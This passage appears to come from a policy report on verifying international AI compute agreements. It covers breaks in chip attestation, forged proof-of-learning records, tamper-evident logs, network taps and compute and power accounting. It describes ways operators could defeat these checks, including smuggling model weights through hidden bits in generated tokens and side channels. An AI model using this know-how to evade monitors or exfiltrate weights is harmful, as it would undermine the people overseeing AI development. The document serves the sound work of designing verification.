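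Every attack in this table targets AMD, but that isn't good evidence that Intel's software protections are stronger. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study both makers but found that they couldn't analyze Intel's checks, which are proprietary and undocumented. AMD publishes more documentation and some source code. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reported critical flaws in Intel's TDX software among more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed in November, with some fixes still pending.

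### The makers trust the building's owner

A maker's threat model lists the attackers that a product should withstand. AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP includes a hostile hypervisor and hostile start-up firmware, so AMD repairs breaks like Fabricked. It excludes physical attacks, so AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, as it explained in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which credits the researchers behind Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise keeps WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail out of scope. Intel has also indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware.

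Excluding physical attacks makes sense for the chipmakers' usual customers. A hospital that rents a protected server worries about hackers, other tenants and perhaps a curious administrator. It can leave physical security to the cloud company, which has no reason to solder a device onto its own machines. In a compliance dispute, however, the company under suspicion controls physical access to the chip. The inspector wants the chip to withstand tampering by its owner, which neither Intel nor AMD promises.

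Buyers can easily miss this limit. All three chipmakers, including Nvidia, exclude physical attacks but don't say so prominently, according to Creative Collaboration's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). They also promote the technology for servers in remote places, where physical access is a leading threat. A treaty drafter who relied on their marketing would overestimate the protection.

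Defenders of attestation reply that a physical attack in a well-run data center is hard to hide. The essay on physical integrity lists armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's sites. An attacker would have to obtain the equipment, get it past the guards, install it on a running server and retrieve the data. Several people would know about the attack, and any of them could leave traces or reveal it.

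This is a good reply when the building belongs to a cloud company with no stake in the dispute. It is weaker when the operator's management orders the attack, because management also controls the guards and the entry records. The operator still has to trust its technicians, though, and the inspector can influence how many it needs. If the inspector accepts a report from any processor that Intel has certified, one stolen key is enough, and the operator could steal it from a second-hand server in a private workshop. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places. The operator of the 12,000 silent chips would then have to attack each server it wanted to forge reports for. At eight GPUs per server and 15 minutes per attack, that is 1,500 servers and about 375 hours of work. Five technicians could finish in two weeks, but any of them might later talk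 to an inspector.

A government may be able to obtain signing keys without entering the building. The essay's author notes that in 2023 the United States issued over 11,000 national security letters, which are demands for records that the recipient has to keep secret. He suspects, and calls this speculative, that Intel and AMD keep the root keys for the processors they make. If so, a state with legal power over a manufacturer might be able to get signing keys from it. A rival state can't rule this out, however well the building is guarded.

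### The limit on what a valid attestation can prove

All of these breaks affect one number, the forgery probability. This is the chance that an operator who broke the rule could still present a valid-looking record. Call it *f*, and let *h* be the chance that an honest operator's chips pass the check. A valid attestation then turns up with probability *h* if the operator kept the rule and *f* if it broke the rule, so it favors compliance by a factor of *h*/*f*. Since *h* can't be more than 1, the factor can't be more than 1/*f*. (The likelihood ratio, as defined earlier, measures evidence of a violation, so here it is the inverse, *f*/*h*.)

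The table assumes that honest chips pass 99% of the time. The last two columns show how much a valid attestation lowers an adjudicator's suspicion.

| Forgery probability | Factor in favor of compliance | Suspicion that began at 50% | Suspicion that began at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 2 | 34% | 5% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | 10% |

Only a lower forgery probability raises the limit. If every honest chip passed, the factor in the 10% row would rise only from 9.9 to 10. Stronger signatures wouldn't help either, because none of the attacks above broke the mathematics of the signature.

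More attestations from the same source don't add much weight. Suppose the forgery probability is 10%, and the operator presents two valid reports from two servers. If the forgeries were independent, the two factors of 9.9 would multiply to 98. But an operator who can forge one report can probably forge the other with the same equipment and staff, so the combined factor stays close to 9.9. The same applies to 12,000 reports, although forging that many may require more staff.

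The forgery probability must also include violators who don't need to forge anything. Suppose an agreement requires every server to run an approved training program and attest to it. Perhaps 30% of violators could train on servers that the inspector doesn't know about, so their attestations would be genuine. If a tenth of the others could forge their reports, *f* would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%, and a valid attestation would favor compliance by a factor of only 2.7. For the rule against undeclared training runs, which approved firmware does nothing to enforce, *f* is close to 100% even without a physical attack on the hardware.

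To estimate *f*, the adjudicator needs to know how many violators would have the skill to forge an attestation, take the risk and escape notice. Laboratory success rates don't measure this. Fabricked worked in every attempt, but that rate applies only to servers without the fix and attackers who try it. If 60% of states that cheated had the means and the will to forge, and 80% of those escaped notice, *f* would be 48%. Nobody has data on such cases, so both sides would dispute any estimate.

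The adjudicator can avoid some of this difficulty by working backward from the decision. Suppose suspicion stands at 50%, and the adjudicator would drop the charge if suspicion fell below 5%. A valid attestation can lower it that far only if *f* is below about 5%. The adjudicator can then ask whether the operator has shown anything that would make forgery that unlikely, such as that somebody else controls the building. This question is easier to argue about than an exact probability.

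Known breaks in trusted execution environments reduce what an operator can prove with a passed attestation much more than what an inspector can prove with a failed one, provided that honest chips rarely fail. If honest chips fail 1% of the time and half of violators can forge a pass, a failure occurs in 50% of violations and 1% of honest cases, a likelihood ratio of 50 in favor of a violation.

### What happens to records signed before a break

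The hardware weakness behind TEE.fail existed before October 2025, so an attestation from 2024 was never as strong as it looked. How much an adjudicator should now discount it depends on the operator. Researchers had described an attack of this type in 2020, when the equipment reportedly cost about $170,000. A state could easily afford that, so the publication of TEE.fail in 2025 hardly changed what a state could do. A small company is much less likely to have had the method in 2024, so its old records deserve more trust.

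With software breaks, the firmware version in the report helps to separate good records from doubtful ones. AMD's notice on Fabricked lists the lowest version number that a repaired chip reports, which is 5 for EPYC 9005 processors. Someone could therefore claim that the operator used Fabricked to forge a January 2026 attestation from one of these processors if it shows version 4, but not if it shows version 5. AMD's chips derive a different signing key for each version, so an operator can't simply write in a higher number.

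But a version 5 report can still lose weight as evidence. The firmware that protects against Mior is dated August 2026, and the attack became public only in November, so an attestation that looked sound in January had lost weight by the end of the year, although its contents had not changed. The adjudicator has to decide both whether the operator ran acceptable firmware and how much the report proves. The first depends on the list that applied on the day the firmware ran, because it would be unfair to punish an operator for a flaw nobody had published. The second depends on everything known by the day of the hearing.

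Manufacturers can revoke stolen keys. The TEE.fail researchers built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. In November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists and told anyone who checks attestations to fetch the new version, which should make the bot's forgeries fail. The forgeries still passed in a sample checking tool that came with the bot, because the tool used an old stored copy of the list. An inspector who relies on a stored list can therefore accept a forgery made with a key the manufacturer has already revoked.

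Revocation has a bigger weakness in a compliance dispute. Intel could revoke the bot's key because the researchers were open about what they had done, whereas a state that stole a key for its own use would keep the theft secret. Revocation also casts doubt on every honest report that the same key signed. A report that the inspector received before the theft is still reliable, since nobody else can change the inspector's copy, but the date of the theft may be impossible to establish. Elod points out in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's user forum, that a thief could take the key while the machine is offline, or months or years before installation if the processor is second-hand.

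Locking the server room after installation is too late unless the processors also get new identities. An inspector could watch the operator reset each processor, and then record the new identifiers and seal the servers. Reports forged under an old identity would then not match the recorded identifiers. This restores trust in later reports for as long as the seals hold, but not in earlier ones.

Issuing new keys does not stop DDRop, because the attacker never steals one. Intel's own firmware signs the false report with a valid key. Inspection is more useful against DDRop than against TEE.fail, because the DDRop device has to stay in the server for the attack to keep working, and an inspector who opens the server can look for it. A TEE.fail attacker can remove the equipment after extracting the key, so an inspection a month later may find an ordinary server.

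### Three ways to deal with chips that can't be trusted

Some researchers want to build chips that rivals could trust. James Petrie and colleagues set out the best-known version in 2025 under the name flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each AI chip would carry a secure processor that monitors how the chip is used, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The parties could agree to change the rules it enforces. The approach is attractive because it could scale, with chips checking their own compliance in any building without an inspector on site.

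Some of the necessary protections existed in earlier versions of SGX on personal computers, which guarded against the techniques behind TEE.fail and DDRop. Intel dropped those safeguards on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, according to Chuang and colleagues, who want more research into combining the safeguards with large memory. Other protections are much further off. The essay on physical integrity describes a project to build open hardware whose signing key depends on tiny physical variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. The signing component alone is a four-year program, and the full protected processor still needs a feasibility study. Even once the design is finished, millions of existing chips would lack this protection, and each government would have to verify that the factory built the new chips as designed.

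A 2026 working draft's design, which puts recording devices on the data center's network cables, avoids the need for a chip that both sides trust. An operator who forged the chips' reports would still have to produce traffic that passed the sample checks in the secure on-site computer. Someone could still tamper with the recording devices or lay a cable around them, but guarding a few dozen devices with seals and cameras that both sides have inspected is more manageable than guarding 12,000 chips inside servers that the operator has to open for repairs. However, the operator has to let foreign equipment into its data center, and a state that refuses can't use this method.

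Baker and colleagues rely less on any single technology and combine three technical layers with three that depend on people. How much the layers help depends on how independent they are. If each layer would miss a secret training run 60% of the time, six independent layers would all miss it only about 5% of the time. But if the operator's control of the building let it defeat all three technical layers together, they would count as one layer, and the chance of a miss would be 13%. The three human layers alone would miss 22%. The technical layers are therefore worth having even then, but an adjudicator who multiplied all six miss rates would greatly overstate the evidence in the operator's favor.

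The three positions conflict less than their advocates' emphasis suggests, because hardened chips and separate devices could both serve as layers in Baker and colleagues' scheme. They disagree mainly about whether chips can ever provide most of the evidence between hostile states. In December 2026 they can't. The operator with the silent chips owns the building and uses hardware with known weaknesses, so an adjudicator might reasonably put the chance that it could forge reports at 50%. Even if the rule were one that attestations could test, 12,000 valid reports would then lower a suspicion of 10% only to about 5%. The operator would help its case more by letting the inspector open any servers the inspector chooses and interview the technicians who worked on them in March.

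## Using logs to check that nothing was left out

An attestation describes one chip at one moment, but an accusation of secret training concerns what thousands of chips did over weeks. To answer it, the operator needs a record of the whole period. The inspector needs to know that nobody has altered this record and that the operator didn't leave any work out of it. Cryptography is good at detecting alterations, but omissions are much harder to detect because no hash or signature can reveal an entry that the operator never wrote.

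### How engineers make a log tamper-evident

In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the one before. The operator can still rewrite any entries it has added since it last sent the newest hash to the inspector, so an agreement might reasonably require it to send the hash every hour.

Checking a single entry in a chain is slow. If 12,000 chips each add one entry a day, the log has 420,000 entries after 35 days, and confirming one of the first means going through all the later ones. A Merkle tree avoids this. The operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, called the root, remains. With eight entries this takes three rounds of pairing. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator shows it together with the hash of entry 4, the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and the hash covering entries 5 to 8. The inspector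 combines them and checks that the result equals the root the operator sent earlier.

The other seven entries stay private as long as the operator mixed a secret random number into each. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so proving that an entry is in a log of 420,000 takes 19 hashes, or about 600 bytes. A similarly short proof shows that today's log contains every entry from yesterday's log, unchanged.

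The operator could still keep two logs, each with a consistent history, and send the root of one to the inspector and the root of the other to the adjudicator. Outside witnesses prevent this. A witness is an organization that receives each new root, checks that the new log extends the previous one, and signs the root. Suppose an agreement names five witnesses and accepts only roots with three signatures. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. If the agreement required four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to cheat, but no new root could be accepted while two witnesses were offline. Witnesses also protect the operator, since the inspector can't later deny that a root existed on the day the witnesses signed it.

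A log with all these protections can still contain false entries. An operator that used 12,000 chips for a secret run on 9 March could write "customer requests, 12,000 chips" that evening, and an inspector in June would correctly find that nobody had changed the entry. Having to commit to entries early does make lying riskier, because the operator has to choose its story before it knows which invoices, power readings or employees the inspector will find.

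### Certificate logs on the web

Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind. When someone visits a website, the site sends the browser a certificate from a certification authority, an organization that browsers trust to check who controls a site. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. The attack prompted Certificate Transparency, a system in which several organizations run public logs of certificates. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless they receive proof that at least two logs contain it. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but the owner of the site can find it in the logs.

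Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes a case in which the owner of an internet address didn't check the public logs. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without permission. Fina submitted them to the logs, but Cloudflare took no action until September 2025, when Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025) appeared on a public mailing list.

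Cloudflare operates certificate logs and alerts its customers to false certificates, but its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses. It also hadn't built enough filtering to handle the number of alerts, so it hadn't turned them on for all its own domains. Fina said that the certificates were internal tests and that it had destroyed the keys. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse but couldn't verify Fina's account. The logs showed that the certificates existed and when, but not how anyone used them.

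An inspector who receives 12,000 entries a day could easily repeat Cloudflare's mistake. In a dispute, the operator could then point out that the inspector had held a suspicious entry for eighteen months without objecting. An agreement should specify who reads the log, how often, and which entries require a response.

A more serious obstacle to copying this system is that certificates get logged because browsers reject unlogged ones. Cloudflare calls its discovery of Fina's certificates lucky, because most software that uses the 1.1.1.1 service doesn't check the logs, so the certificates would have worked there without being logged. A secret training run also works equally well whether or not the operator logs it, so an inspector needs another way to find unlogged work.

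### Recording traffic at the cable

One way to guard against omissions is to have something other than the operator write the log. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would do this with network taps, which are recording devices on the network cables. Taps are an established technology. Deutsche Börse, for example, has used 60 to monitor its exchange network in Frankfurt.

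Each tap sits on a cable between a group of servers and everything outside the group, and hashes the passing data block by block. Its circuits are fixed, so there is no software to attack, and it doesn't interpret the data. The hashes pass through a splitter, essentially two fused strands of glass, which sends the same light to the operator and the inspector. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sends nothing else. A rigged tap could hide information in the last digits of a timestamp, so the tap doesn't add one, and each side records when the hashes arrive. The operator keeps the data and can provide a list of what each run of hashes covers, such as the answer to a particular request.

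The data for the inspector's random samples goes into a sealed room inside the data center. The room holds at least three sets of computers, and the operator, the inspector and a third party each trust a different set. Each set checks the data against the hashes, recomputes the work that supposedly produced it, and looks for violations of the rules. A result leaves the room only if all the sets agree. If they find nothing wrong, the result might be only the list of hashes they checked.

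Random sampling keeps the inspector's workload manageable. If a share *p* of the blocks is false, *n* random checks find at least one false block with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 checks, the inspector has a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 1% of blocks. Catching one that falsifies 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed stays the same however much traffic the data center handles.

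Cankaya would treat missing data, or data that doesn't match its hash, as an outright failure by the operator. This seems fair for isolated cases of lost data, since an honest operator can protect itself by keeping spare copies. If the data matches but the recomputed work doesn't, the operator may have misdescribed the work or there may be a technical fault, so Cankaya would investigate before drawing a conclusion. Cankaya would also investigate if the computers in the room disagreed.

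The operator chooses what to write in its own log, but the taps hash all traffic as it crosses the cable, so the operator can't omit or invent blocks in that record afterwards. False entries in the operator's log also become riskier, because they have to match data whose hashes the inspector already holds.

### What the taps miss

The taps record only what crosses the cable. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a version for the point where a data center connects to the outside world. They acknowledge that taps there don't directly prevent secret work, only the removal of its results. An operator could train a forbidden model and leave it in the building, and the hashes would still match. The first sample rule bars the training itself, so clean samples from the boundary are weak evidence that the operator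 complied.

Taps around smaller groups of chips would help. Cankaya suggests groups of a few hundred for chips that only answer users' requests. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 300 chips would need more than two and a half years to reach 10^25 operations. A faster secret run would have to spread over many groups, and its traffic would cross the taps. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connection out of each group so that it can carry text but is too slow for efficient training. Neither approach works easily at a site that has permission to train, because declared training also sends data between thousands of chips, at rates that make the cables much harder to tap.

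Even ordinary answers can carry hidden data, because language models choose their words partly at random and recomputing an answer may not reproduce every choice exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. In the worst case, someone could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity in less than three days, or out of a 50,000-chip data center in a little over nine. Cankaya and colleagues cite evidence that exact recomputation, which would close this route, is becoming practical. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar system that measures how well a permitted computation predicts each sampled output, since better predictions leave less room for hidden data.

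The operator might also bypass the cable, for example by sending data by radio or through the power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a three-week study, estimates that guards, enclosures, sensors and jamming could limit such leaks to a few kilobits per second, with materials for less than 1% of the cluster's cost. At five kilobits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about fifty years to leak, but a short message, such as the answer to one important question, would still get out in seconds.

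The hardware also needs testing. The simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second. They point to existing equipment that runs at that speed. As of December 2026, the taps are a design that negotiators could fund, and adjudicators should not expect evidence from them yet.

### Counting what the chips could have done

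Compute accounting addresses omission from the other direction, by subtracting the declared work from everything the chips could have done:

unexplained operations = (chips × seconds × useful speed) − declared operations

A chip's useful speed is how fast it makes progress on its task. It is lower than the manufacturer's peak figure because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

Suppose a data center has 50,000 chips, each with a useful speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the chips could have performed about 5.2 × 10^25 operations. Declared workloads account for 4.9 × 10^25, which leaves about 2.8 × 10^24 unexplained. That is 28% of the 10^25 operations in the first sample rule, so the chips could not also have done a whole forbidden run that month. Unlike an attestation, this argument doesn't depend on which firmware the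 chips ran.

The result depends on the useful speed. A 5% error in that figure changes the total by 2.6 × 10^24, almost as much as the unexplained amount. The table shows the result for several speeds, keeping the declared work the same.

| Useful speed per chip (operations per second) | Possible operations in 30 days | Unexplained | Share of a 10^25 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^14 | 4.9 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 2% |
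| 4.0 × 10^14 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 28% |
| 4.2 × 10^14 | 5.4 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^24 | 54% |
| 5.0 × 10^14 | 6.5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 158% |

The last row is plausible. If the chip's theoretical peak is 10^15 operations per second, that row corresponds to 50% utilization. Baker and colleagues say developers commonly achieve this in training, and they report utilization from under 1% to around 90% across all kinds of work.

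An inspector could guard against hidden capacity by assuming a high speed, but honest operators would then look guilty. If the chips ran declared work around the clock at 40% of peak speed and the inspector assumed 50%, a fifth of the chip-hours would seem to be missing. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on the best utilization anyone has achieved with similar work and equipment, and helping operators who fall short to reach it. They admit that this help may be hard to win support for, because it amounts to giving a rival better technology.

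Small errors also add up. Over twelve such months the 50,000 chips could perform 6.2 × 10^26 operations, and a constant 5% error would come to 3.1 × 10^25, enough for three forbidden runs. To rule out even one, the inspector would have to know the total to within about 1.6%. With the same percentage error, a site with ten times as many chips would have ten times the uncertainty, while the limit would stay at 10^25. An adjudicator should therefore ask for the unexplained amount over the whole time that a secret run could have lasted, rather than for a single month.

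The operator can also distort the subtraction by overstating its declared work. Baker and colleagues describe operators claiming to have run the same job more often than they did, or submitting programs padded with calculations the chips never performed. The inspector therefore has to look for duplicates and examine the code, as well as recompute samples of the work. With taps in place, the operator would also have to produce traffic to match any invented job.

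The operator has less to prove for the 12,000 silent chips. If it can prove that declared work took up more than about a third of the 1.5 × 10^25 operations those chips could have performed, the rest is too small for a complete forbidden run on them in those weeks. The inspector would still have to consider whether the operator started the run earlier, finished it later, or used other chips as well.

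### Power meters as a second measure

Chips draw more electricity when they do more computation, so an inspector can also estimate the total from a power meter. The inspector multiplies the energy used by the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy. If each of the 50,000 chips draws 700 watts, they use 25.2 million kilowatt-hours in 30 days. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a 700-watt chip performs about 5.7 × 10^11 operations per joule, which again gives a total of 5.2 × 10^25 operations.

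A 1% error in the meter would change this total by only about 5 × 10^23. The rate of operations per joule is much less certain. Baker and colleagues explain that it varies with the number format, the amount of data moving to and from memory, the chip's clock speed and its temperature. They think small errors may be achievable for a known type of work, but the same meter reading can correspond to different numbers of operations depending on whether the chips were training or answering users. The inspector also needs to measure the rate on a reference chip, because a rate calculated from the assumed useful speed, as in the example above, contains the same error as the first estimate and can't correct it.

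Training software often repeats calculations to avoid storing the results. The repeats use power, but they don't count if the rule covers only distinct operations. If a fifth of the 5.2 × 10^25 operations were repeats, an honest operator's declared total would be about 10^25 operations below the meter's estimate, a gap as large as a forbidden run.

The inspector must also choose where to measure power. A few standard meters can cover a whole data center, but their readings include the power used by cooling and other equipment, which the inspector has to subtract. Measuring each chip avoids that problem but may require redesigning the servers. At either level, someone has to check for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Inspectors could read the meters on site with the operator watching, as nuclear inspectors do, so that the readings don't have to leave the building over a network.

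Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone can show what a chip was doing if a state is trying to disguise it. The readings are better at exposing a false claim that chips were idle. If an idle chip draws 100 watts, the 12,000 silent chips would have used about 1 million kilowatt-hours in their 35 days, against 7 million at full load. An operator that said the chips were idle could not easily explain the higher figure. If it said they were doing declared work, the higher figure would fit both its account and the inspector's, so the inspector would have to test the training records.

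## Testing a training record by recomputing parts of it

An electricity meter can't distinguish declared training from secret training, so the operator of the 12,000 silent chips has to produce the record of the work it says they did. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that tested such records by repeating every developer's training runs in full would spend as much on computing as all the developers together. Since 2021 researchers have therefore looked for ways to test a record by repeating only small parts of it, a method called replay.

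### How a replay works

A model consists of a large set of numbers called weights, which training changes in many small steps. In each step, the program takes a batch of training examples and calculates the gradient, a list of numbers with one for each weight. It then uses the gradient to shift the weights so that the model does slightly better on those examples. Anyone who has the weights from before a step, the batch and the settings can repeat the step.

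*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to test a training record by recomputing parts of it. The test is meant for disputes over stolen models. If two companies claim the same model, only the one that trained it should be able to show how it was trained. During training, the company saves the weights at intervals, along with a list of the examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the step size. It can commit to the hashes immediately and reveal the examples only if a dispute arises.

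A new model usually starts from random weights, so the inspector first runs a statistical test to check whether the starting weights look as if they came from the random process the company names. On ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, seven steps of training were enough on average to make the weights fail. This makes it hard for a thief to present a stolen trained model as a random starting point. The inspector then picks two neighboring checkpoints, loads the earlier one, repeats the training steps between them, and measures how far the result is from the later one. The segment passes if the distance is below an agreed tolerance.

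Jia and colleagues tried this on ResNet-20 and on ResNet-50, which has about 24 million weights. Each run took 78,000 steps, in 200 passes through the data. One checkpoint per pass was enough, and many teams already save that many. In each pass, the inspector repeated the segments in which the weights had changed most, because splicing two genuine records together leaves a large jump at the join. Repeating 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would give the inspector a 1 in 390 chance of hitting that jump, while looking for the largest changes would find it immediately.

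### Why the results never match exactly

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers at once, in an order that depends on the chip and its software. An honest repeat of a training step can therefore produce slightly different weights, and the difference carries into every later step.

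Jia and colleagues measured the difference as a share of the distance between two models trained separately from different starting points. It was about 0.1% after one repeated step, but more than 95% after a repeat of the whole ResNet-20 run, even with the same starting weights and data order. The repeated model was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model, so a full rerun would not have verified the record even if the inspector had enough computing power for it. The inspector has to check short segments, starting each one from a checkpoint in the record.

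Rounding differences also prevent the inspector from checking a repeated segment by comparing its hash with the one in the record. A difference in one final digit changes the hash completely, so the inspector needs both sets of weights to measure how far apart they are.

Training software has settings that force some calculations into a fixed order. On ResNet-20, these settings cut the error of the full repeat to a little under 60%, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. On ResNet-50, they didn't reduce the error.

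The inspector therefore has to choose a tolerance above the differences that arise in honest recomputation and far below the distance between unrelated models. Honest operators will fail the test if the tolerance is too tight, and forged records can pass if it is too loose. Jia and colleagues suggest that a law could set the acceptable range, so that any argument about it would at least take place before anyone is accused.

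### Forged records that passed

Jia and colleagues argued from experiments, without a proof, that forging a record would take at least as much work as training. Within a year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) refuted this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. They forged records using invented checkpoints and training images altered too slightly for a person to notice. The forger needed the finished model and training data it could alter. By the team's count, a forged ResNet-20 record could pass after about 31,000 gradient calculations, compared with 78,000 for honest training. The attack also worked on ResNet-50 and a third image classifier, and with data that didn't overlap with the original training set.

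Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this forgery depended on settings that favored the forger. It failed when the inspector, rather than the forger, chose how often to save checkpoints and required them about ten times as often. They also found two forgeries that take less computation and that more frequent checkpoints don't prevent. They tested both new forgeries on the same small image models.

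One attack exploits the fixed tolerance. If neighboring checkpoints in a forged record are closer together than the tolerance, the comparison passes whatever the inspector calculates. The forger needs the finished model and the value of the tolerance, and does almost no computing. The forgery passed even when the inspector repeated every step. The other attack exploits the practice of checking only the largest changes. A forger who knows how many segments the inspector will repeat can do genuine work on exactly that many and invent the rest. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove this kind of check secure without a better theory of how training behaves.

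Choi and colleagues close the gap in the tolerance by dividing the replay error by the distance that the weights moved during the segment. If an honest segment moves the weights by 50 units and the repeat ends 0.5 units from the recorded weights, the error is 1%. If a forged segment moves them by only 0.1 units and the repeat ends 0.1 units away, the error is 100%. Jia and colleagues had already suggested adding some random checks to the checks of the largest changes.

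These repairs don't settle the matter for compliance disputes. Proof-of-learning is meant to stop a thief from producing a record for less than the cost of training. In a compliance dispute, the forger would be an operator accused of breaking a training limit, who did train the model and has the true record but wants to present a false one. That operator may be willing to spend more on the false record than it spent on the original training.

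### Fixing the record before training starts

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) set out this stricter standard. The check must reject a false record even if the forger knows the true one and is willing to use, say, twice the original computation to make the forgery. Shavit left finding a method that meets the standard as an open problem, but he suggested several ways to make forgery harder.

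The operator could commit to its settings and training data before the run begins, when it doesn't yet know the later weights and so can't prepare false data that would lead to them. The inspector can also keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that an operator who submits a false record risks failing a test it doesn't know about. Shavit would also require every run to start from random weights that a known formula generates. Otherwise, an operator could evade a limit on run size by reporting one run of 3 × 10^25 operations as four separate runs, each under 10^25 and starting where the last one ended.

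But many legitimate runs start from an existing model. Jia and colleagues would accept such a run only with records for every earlier model in the chain, back to one trained from random weights. Longer chains increase the risk of wrongly rejecting an honest operator. If an honest record passes 95% of the time, a chain of three passes about 86% of the time.

Shavit also proposed linking records to chips by having firmware on each chip hash the part of the model in the chip's memory at random moments, about once every ten days. The operator would then have to supply a training record that accounted for every hash the inspector found. Since an operator with physical control of a chip can tamper with it, inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for signs of damage and read the hashes from them.

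Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors must sample for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. An operator with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need about 770 of them sampled a year if the limit is 10^25 operations, but only 60 if the limit is 1.3 × 10^26, because a larger run has to use more of the chips. These figures hold for runs that reach twice the limit, since a hash proves a violation only if the chip took it after the run had passed the limit. Checking ten million faster chips worldwide for runs of around 10^25 operations would take about 232,000 examinations a year. He thought some 230 inspectors could manage this, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

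Choi and colleagues, who include Shavit, turned the idea of an early commitment into a working method. The operator hashes all its training data and uses the hash to generate both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single character in the data changes both. An operator who later wanted to swap in a more innocent data set would have to find one whose order fits the checkpoints already saved, and no known way of finding one is faster than guessing.

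They also found a test that doesn't repeat any training. A language model is better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it hasn't seen, and this advantage fades over the following segments. The inspector can take 1% of the data that the operator lists for a segment and check whether the next checkpoint predicts it unusually well. Together with the check on the data order, this takes about 1.3% of the computation used for the original training. The test detected invented checkpoints, and it distinguished honestly reported segments from those in which the operator had skipped as little as 5% of the listed data. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and others used published models with up to a billion.

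This test can't detect extra data, because the inspector can only ask about text the operator has listed. In one experiment the trainer secretly added programming code equal to 5% of the data in one of the run's 18 segments. The prediction test showed nothing unusual, but the weights had changed more than in the other segments, and a replay of that segment confirmed the difference. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that neither test would detect a modest addition to a few segments.

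The early commitment also fails for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The operator can't hash this data in advance because the model produces it during training. If the operator saved the attempts, an inspector can still repeat the steps, but can be less sure that the operator didn't fabricate the attempts afterwards to fit the weights. This is a serious gap because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in their strongest models.

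### Systems from 2026

Most of the recent work comes from people who want to check business partners or scientific claims, and its assumptions suit those purposes.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, moved the recomputation to the trainer's own machines. After every step, their software records a compact summary of the weights in a hash chain, and it immediately repeats a random 1% of the steps. An outsider then only has to check the resulting file, which takes one ordinary processor. In tests, the system caught added, removed and swapped data almost every time once the amount was large enough to corrupt a model. The largest test used a model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs. The software increased training time by at most 19%.

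For speed, a scrambled program on the trainer's computer signs the file, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate the program. That assumption may be good enough for the public ranking of research results that they built. But a state could have a team of specialists work on the program for months, so an adjudicator should not accept the assumption in a dispute between governments.

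*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a company pays a contractor to adapt an existing model. After the contractor commits to its checkpoints, a public source of randomness selects which training segments to repeat, and a committee repeats them. The committee compares the gradients calculated at the end of each segment rather than the weights. Many small shifts in the weights can look harmless, and Su and colleagues found that gradients distinguish honest rounding from tampering more clearly.

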